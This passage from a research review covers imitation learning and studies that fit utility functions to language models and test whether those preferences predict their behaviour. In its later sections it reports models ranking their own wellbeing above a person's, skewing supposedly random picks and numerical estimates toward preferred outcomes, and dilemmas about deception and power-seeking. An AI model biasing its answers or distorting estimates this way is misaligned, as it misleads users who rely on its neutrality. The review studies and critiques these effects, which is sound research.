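The proof uses two machines, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps their own machine steady but would destabilise the other, and the recordings are too sparse to show which machine the copy will control. Doing nothing would leave either machine steady but wouldn't match the expert's actions. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert closely will therefore destabilise one of the two machines.

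Fitting an objective doesn't avoid this problem, because the theorem covers every method that learns from the recordings without interacting further with the machine. That includes inverse reinforcement learning and methods that are given the true costs. A learner that was given the dynamics could avoid the problem.

The theorem applies to smooth policies that choose one action at a time from the current state, with at most a fixed amount of noise. Committing to several actions at once, as many robots do, can prevent errors from growing exponentially, and so can sufficiently varied demonstrations. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their hard cases, which they had designed to be difficult, plain cloning drifted far off course. Policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better, but applying no control at all eventually beat every learned policy. The walking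 figure that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, and the cloned policies did not get worse over 500 steps, so exponential growth is a risk to test for but not one to expect everywhere.

### Right predictions for the wrong reason

Some copies fail because they respond to the wrong feature of the situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 frames in every 200, and the light lags by one frame. The rule is wrong only at the start and end of each braking spell, so it predicts 99% of the driver's actions. It fails when the network drives, because the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car never starts braking.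 An identical network trained without the dashboard in view has to respond to the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five standard control tasks by adding the previous action to the policy's observations. Policies trained with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those trained without it, or never did. In the video game Pong, the policy with the extra information predicted unseen expert actions more accurately but played worse.

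They point to the same pattern in driving experiments by Dequan Wang and colleagues in GTA V. A policy that was given the car's recent path predicted unseen human driving better than one that wasn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99). But the first policy covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. Testing both policies on more data from the same driver would have favoured the worse one, much as the Bradley-Terry fit to two pairs looked perfect until someone compared C with A.

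De Haan and colleagues looked for the real causes by training one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then trying different subsets in the environment and keeping those that earned the most reward. On two of the tasks, tens of trials recovered most of the lost performance. This method uses the true reward, so it goes beyond copying. Later work has mostly addressed particular cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that see past observations and learn to repeat their last action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists other cases, such as driving policies that stay stopped once they have stopped, and robots that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. It adds that nobody has shown that a fix for one of these cases works on another, except for repeatedly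 asking the expert, which is resource-intensive.

Fitted rewards can have the same fault. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which rewards learned from comparisons relied on the wrong features, even with many comparisons. The consequences may be worse with a fitted reward, because a copy responds to a misleading feature when it appears, while an optimiser searches for ways to produce it.

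### When judging is easier than doing

An old argument for fitting a reward first is that the reward may be simpler than the behaviour. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze from any starting point requires knowing the right direction in every square. A learner might therefore need less data to learn the reward than to learn the behaviour.

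In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on language models. They compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model, with fitting a reward model first. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was fitted to. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods lead to the same policy if the possible reward models and policies correspond one to one and the optimisation is exact.

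In experiments on summarising Reddit posts, the longer route, through a reward model, did better than running DPO directly on the human comparisons. Both routes used the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser. In the longer route, the reward model ranked 25 sampled summaries for each post, and DPO then trained the policy on the best and worst. Judged by GPT-4o, this route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the margin stayed roughly constant as the amount of data varied. The reward model could even improve a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons, with no new human data.

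Several other explanations fit the results poorly. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples helped by making optimisation easier. The advantage also persisted when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, so it didn't depend on the reward model having more varied data. Swamy and colleagues then tested cases where judging should be no easier than writing. For two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. It disappeared when they scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference, because a judge then needs to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can write it down.

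These two predictions make the explanation fairly convincing for summarisation. But both methods relied on the Bradley-Terry model, and DPO contains an implicit reward, so the experiment compares two ways of using a single scale and doesn't test whether people's preferences fit one. For some inconsistent agents, the behaviour is simpler to learn than a reward function. The employer in Tversky's example follows a short rule about IQ and experience, which a policy could copy easily, but no reward function reproduces all of the resulting choices.

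### Predicting people's choices in new samples

Economists who predict how people choose between gambles can likewise fit a theory of what people value, or let a flexible algorithm learn the pattern of answers directly. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on 44 groups of experimental subjects from 14 papers, with an average of about 2,750 answers per group. Each answer was a *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that a person considers as good as a given gamble with two possible prizes.

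One of the theories was expected utility, with a single parameter for how quickly extra money loses its value. The other was *cumulative prospect theory*, which can treat gains and losses differently and distorts probabilities. In their version, a probability $p$ receives the weight

$$w(p)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

With $\delta=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, a 1% chance counts as about 9%. The flexible algorithms were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression, which predicts from answers to similar gambles.

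When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same group, both algorithms predicted better than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. Prospect theory's error averaged only 1.06 times that of the random forest, while expected utility's averaged 1.21 times. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) likewise reports that machine learning now predicts better than classic economic models on several tasks, including choice under uncertainty.

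The ranking changed when they trained the methods on one group and predicted another. They divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to the new group itself, so a ratio of 1 is about as good as possible. The ratio ran from 1.02 at the 5th percentile to 2.62 at the 95th for prospect theory, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest often did just as well as prospect theory, but its largest errors were much worse.

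New gambles, rather than new people, seem to have caused most of these failures. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had faced the same gambles, the ranges were almost identical for all the methods. A random forest predicts by averaging answers from its training data, so its prediction can never exceed the largest of them. If all those answers were below \$100 and the new gamble is an even chance of \$1,000 or nothing, the forest must predict less than \$100. An expected utility model in which utility is the square root of the prize predicts \$250, which may be wrong but is on the right scale.

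This evidence from real people is the best here that fitting a theory of value can beat copying answers outside typical situations. It is weaker evidence for fitting a consistent objective, because prospect theory includes systematic distortions that expected utility rules out. It also concerns only prediction. Correctly predicting that someone will overpay for a 1% chance of winning doesn't tell us whether an assistant should buy them the ticket.

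A model can also combine the two approaches. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network trained first on data simulated from an economic theory and then on real data. It priced financial options much better than either the theory or a purely data-driven model, although option prices reflect whole markets rather than one person's choices.

### What copying gives up

A copy can improve on a noisy agent. If someone takes the right action 70% of the time at each of ten steps, they get all ten right in about 3% of attempts. A copy that always takes their most common action gets all ten right every time. But copying the most common action corrects only errors that vary from one occasion to the next. Alice's most common action on each of the first eight days is to wait, so the copy waits too. A copy of the agent with cyclic choices would go round the cycle every time.

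To remove a systematic error, the developer has to decide what the agent was trying to achieve, and may decide wrongly. Suppose Alice's paper brings a reward of 2.5 and the effort of writing it subtracts 1. A copy of Alice hands it in on day nine and gains almost 1.5. A system with the right reward writes it on day one and does only slightly better, by avoiding the tiny penalty for delay. A system that takes her waiting as evidence that the paper is worth less than 1 never writes it and loses the whole 1.5. Unless the fit is very reliable, copying is the better choice for this task.

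The case for fitting an objective is stronger when people can recognise a good result but seldom produce one. If a person solves a type of puzzle once in a thousand attempts, a faithful copy solves it about as rarely, while a system that searches for answers the person would accept might solve it routinely. But such a system would also find any wrong answers the person would accept by mistake, which a copy would rarely produce.

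## Whether utilities fitted to language models predict what they do elsewhere

Researchers who fit a utility function to a person's choices can rarely observe that person in an unrelated task the next day. With a language model, they can ask thousands of questions about its preferences, fit a utility function to the answers, and give it an unrelated task minutes later. Each task starts a new conversation, so the model can't adjust its later behaviour to match its earlier answers.

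### From forced choices to a utility

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm chose which pairs to ask about, favouring those with similar fitted utilities and few earlier comparisons.

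They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, a relative of Bradley-Terry in which an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next. The utility of outcome $i$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher draw:

$$P(i\succ j)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. If $\mu_i$ is 1 higher than $\mu_j$ and both variances are 0.5, $i$ wins 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it wins 69%. Giving each outcome its own variance helps when a language model judges some outcomes erratically. But the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so the Thurstonian model can't represent circular preferences either.

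Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and many open models. They measured *held-out accuracy*, the share of unseen pairs of options for which the fitted utilities correctly predict the model's usual choice. Accuracy rose steadily with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Linear readouts of a model's internal activations also predicted its choices, more accurately in larger models.

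The utilities carried over to somewhat different questions. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The most widely discussed results were exchange rates between lives. For $N$ lives of kind $X$, the researchers fitted the curve $U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$. If two kinds have the same slope $a$, then $N_i$ lives of one are worth $N_j$ of the other when

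$$\frac{N_i}{N_j}=e^{(b_j-b_i)/a}$$

By this measure GPT-4o traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The same research also gives a reason to doubt that these models are fully consistent. When GPT-4o chose between \$1,000 now and larger sums later, its choices followed a hyperbolic discount curve, and this kind of discounting leads people to reverse their preferences as a date approaches. Larger models fitted the curve better than smaller ones. But every question offered an immediate \$1,000, so the experiment couldn't show whether the models would reverse a choice between two future sums as the dates approached.

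### Wording, order and forced choice

A utility function fitted to a model's answers may partly reflect how the questions were asked. Mazeika and colleagues checked for this in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them, relabelling the options and placing them after long software engineering logs. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across all these changes.

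*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports much less stability when the form of the answer changes. In its experiments, models rated job applicants' cover letters, and the cultural preferences implied by the ratings shifted when the models had to give reasons first or rate letters separately instead of in pairs. The two sets of results are compatible because correlations across 500 very different outcomes depend mostly on large differences, such as the one between a kayak and an asteroid, and can stay high while finer distinctions change.

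The paper also repeated the comparison of lives from different countries. GPT-4o's choices produced a ranking when it had to favour one country at least slightly. When the scale included "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair, so all 11 countries scored the same. The paper concludes that the question format largely creates such preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that a model may deny favouring any country when asked directly while its forced choices still follow a pattern. A chatbot can decline to rank lives, but a system allocating scarce medicine may have to rank patients. Forced choices might predict its behaviour better than direct answers, but only a test of such a system could show whether they do.

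Option order raises a similar problem. Even large models sometimes picked "A" (or "B") whichever outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when they have to pick one option, because counting these answers as 50–50 made the fitted utilities predict much better. But a fixed bias towards one letter would produce the same improvement if it only decided choices between outcomes the model valued about equally. Such a bias would also affect decisions in practice, because people don't usually ask a model again with the options swapped.

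### Which consistency tests models pass

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investments, such as one with a 5% expected return and a 10% standard deviation against one with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation. Some of the models were open, and others were proprietary models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

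A language model picks its next token by the Boltzmann formula, with its internal scores, called *logits*, as the values and its temperature setting as $1/\beta$. Buchanan and Foster could therefore read the values behind a one-token choice directly from open models, but for proprietary models they had to estimate them from repeated answers, as one would with people.

The models were given numerical tests based on six axioms of rational choice. They did almost perfectly on three, preferring investments with higher returns and lower risk, responding smoothly to small changes, and ranking investments without cycles. They did worst on two others. Moving an investment to a different place in the list could change its value, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. In the Boltzmann formula, a third option shouldn't affect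 the odds between the first two, but adding it changes the prompt, which can change every score.

These failures mostly affect the strength of preferences, not their order. An irrelevant option that moves the odds from 95:5 to 85:15 leaves the model's usual choice unchanged, but one that moves them from 55:45 to 45:55 reverses it. Held-out accuracy measures only which option wins, so a fit can score well even when the gaps between utilities depend on which other options are offered.

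Language models' social preferences can also depend on how a choice is presented. In Federal Reserve research, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard model of inequality aversion to language models' choices about dividing money. Most models favoured equal splits, and the fitted aversion was stronger than in similar experiments with people. But when the researchers hid the social context, the choices shifted towards higher payoffs, so a utility fitted to the original version would have mispredicted choices in the reworded one.

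### Offering a model what it prefers

In all these tests, a model chooses or judges. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) instead tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

They first fitted Thurstonian utilities for each model in four areas, which were saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting US policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Some of these choices were easy to predict, since most outcomes included a number of lives and the models nearly always preferred saving more of the same group. But accuracy was 92.1% even for policies, which had no such numbers.

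Each model then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote two entries, one with an outcome from the top third of its ranking at stake and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared each pair in both orders without seeing the outcomes.

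If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage.

Zhou and Ackerman used the same tasks to check that other changes to the prompt could affect quality.

| First version against second | First version's win rate | 95% interval |
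|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for maximum effort against no request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The request for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made essays about 17 words longer and incident reports about 66 words longer, and it improved features such as depth of argument. Preferred outcomes made them 0.3 and 1.6 words longer, respectively. The harmful outcomes were projects such as developing bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Some models refused to write for these, but even after the researchers excluded the refusals, the remaining entries were worse than usual.

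Several simple explanations of the null result fail. The models had room to improve, because their entries for preferred outcomes were no better than ordinary entries, and asking the models for effort had easily produced better ones. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference, and larger gaps in fitted utility did not reliably produce larger differences in quality.

### What the null result leaves open

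More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties, so the win rate describes only the 3,865 pairs in which the judges saw a difference. Among those pairs, the interval rules out an average advantage of more than about four percentage points. This is strong evidence against a large general effect on these tasks, but there could still be a small one.

Fitted utilities also have no natural zero, so a low-ranked outcome can still be worth pursuing. Saving one Norwegian ranked near the bottom of GLM-5.1's list of countries, but it still means saving a life. An agent that cared about both high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes could reasonably do its best for either. This would explain why performance was no better for preferred outcomes than for less preferred ones. It would not explain why Zhou and Ackerman also found no improvement for higher-utility outcomes over a competition with nothing at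 stake.

Fitted utilities may predict behavior better for outcomes that a model ranks as worse than nothing. In the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's shorter account of the work, this advantage came entirely from the policy questions and looked like worse work for disliked policies, not better work for liked ones. That resembles the effect of harmful outcomes, but it is only one group of pairs, and the overall trend was indistinguishable from zero.

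A commenter on that account suggested that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes changed behaviour in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. Another commenter asked how people would behave in the same experiment, which nobody tested. The answer matters for the comparison with human desires, because a person who prefers pandas to cockroaches might not write a better essay about bicycle lanes to save pandas.

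Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences found by forced choice don't motivate behaviour as desires do in people, so worrying rankings aren't necessarily a safety problem. The claim about motivation is well supported for the work they tested, but the claim about safety is weaker, because a ranking can do harm without increasing the model's effort. If an assistant ranks one nationality above another, that could affect whom it recommends for help, even if it writes equally good essays for both.

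### Advice, refusals and effort

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested this kind of recommendation in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They used five frontier models from two unnamed developers and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. Each model compared 72 potential donation recipients in pairs. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and closely resemble Bradley-Terry scores.

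In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to support. The ranking implied by the models' advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the ranking from their preferences. When the user had \$100,000 to divide, the models advised giving more to the recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.91. All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

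Performance was much harder to predict. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages after being told that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate for them, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest positive relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. Preferences had no detectable effect on performance in longer tasks involving web searches or computer security, but these tests compared only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

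The correlations with donation advice overstate how well the utilities transfer, because asking which recipient a model prefers is close to asking which one a user should choose. Even in people, broad measures predict specific behaviour poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* makes this point about personality traits, and argues that tests of language models should ask about intentions towards the specific behaviour being predicted.

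Newer models' preferences also influence their answers when the user has asked them not to let this happen. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100, then in new conversations asked them to pick one of two activities at random. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. Giving the model a tool that reported the current time to a millionth of a second, which it could have used to choose fairly, reduced the correlation only to 0.53. The model often looked at the time first and then decided which digits would mean which activity. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their highest reasoning setting, but did at lower ones.

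These correlations may reflect the models' judgments about the user's welfare as well as their own preferences. For example, a model could avoid a risky activity because it judges the activity to be bad for the user. Ratings of the user's welfare usually predicted the picks less well than the models' own preferences did, but the two were too similar to separate completely.

Attaching outcomes to a task can also affect a model's answer. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and a lower one would send it to a bad cause, or the reverse. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that helped the good cause, though GPT-5.5 shifted much less than the Claude and Gemini models. The contrast between good and bad causes is much stronger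 than most of the contrasts Zhou and Ackerman used, and a model can change a number far more easily than it can improve an essay.

A smaller experiment most directly challenges the idea that preferences don't affect effort. Betley and colleagues told models to send bitcoin to a recipient through a tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. The correlation between the number of attempts and how much a model said it liked a donation to that recipient was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With about fifteen recipients per model, the lowest figure could easily be due to chance, though the highest is less likely to be.

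Zhou and Ackerman's result may therefore not extend to every kind of effort. Persisting with a payment involves repeated decisions about whether to continue, and each decision involves the recipient. In the essay task, the outcome is unrelated to the text the model is writing. The studies also tested different models and used different measures of preference, so a fair comparison would have to run both tasks on the same models with the same fitted utilities.

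### From dilemmas to harmful requests

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, tried to predict more serious behaviour. They gave more than 20 models 3,000 dilemmas, such as whether to report another AI system for falsifying its results if the report would halt promising medical trials. Each action supported certain values, such as truthfulness or care. The researchers counted every choice as a win for the values it supported and used Elo ratings to rank 16 values for each model.

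These rankings differed sharply from the ones models gave when asked directly which values mattered more, with a correlation of −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked directly but first in the dilemmas. Choices in the dilemmas were also more consistent across contexts than direct answers were across wordings. But both methods used hypothetical questions, so the result doesn't show which ranking would better predict what a model does with a real patient's records.

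Chiu and colleagues report that many of the values predicted risky behaviour, such as deception or seeking power, within the dilemmas. That test is partly circular because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled both the values and the risky behaviour behind each action, so the link between them could come from its own associations. The value rankings also had some predictive power on HarmBench, a separate benchmark of harmful behaviour and a more independent test.

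Slama and colleagues point out that this compares different models and doesn't predict how one model's behaviour varies. A developer's safety training could change both a model's choices in dilemmas and its response to harmful requests, without the ranked values causing either. The correlation could still help decide which new models need closer testing, but it would be less useful for predicting which requests a particular model will mishandle.

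A model's choices also depend on its beliefs. It may recommend a charity because it values the cause, or because it thinks the charity spends money well, and these explanations predict different advice after news of a scandal. Even a correctly fitted utility can mispredict behaviour in a new setting, as Bellot and colleagues showed for agents with unknown beliefs about cause and effect. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, address part of this problem by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then fitting the costs that best explain the decision given those probabilities. The method still assumes that the reported probabilities guide the model's choices.
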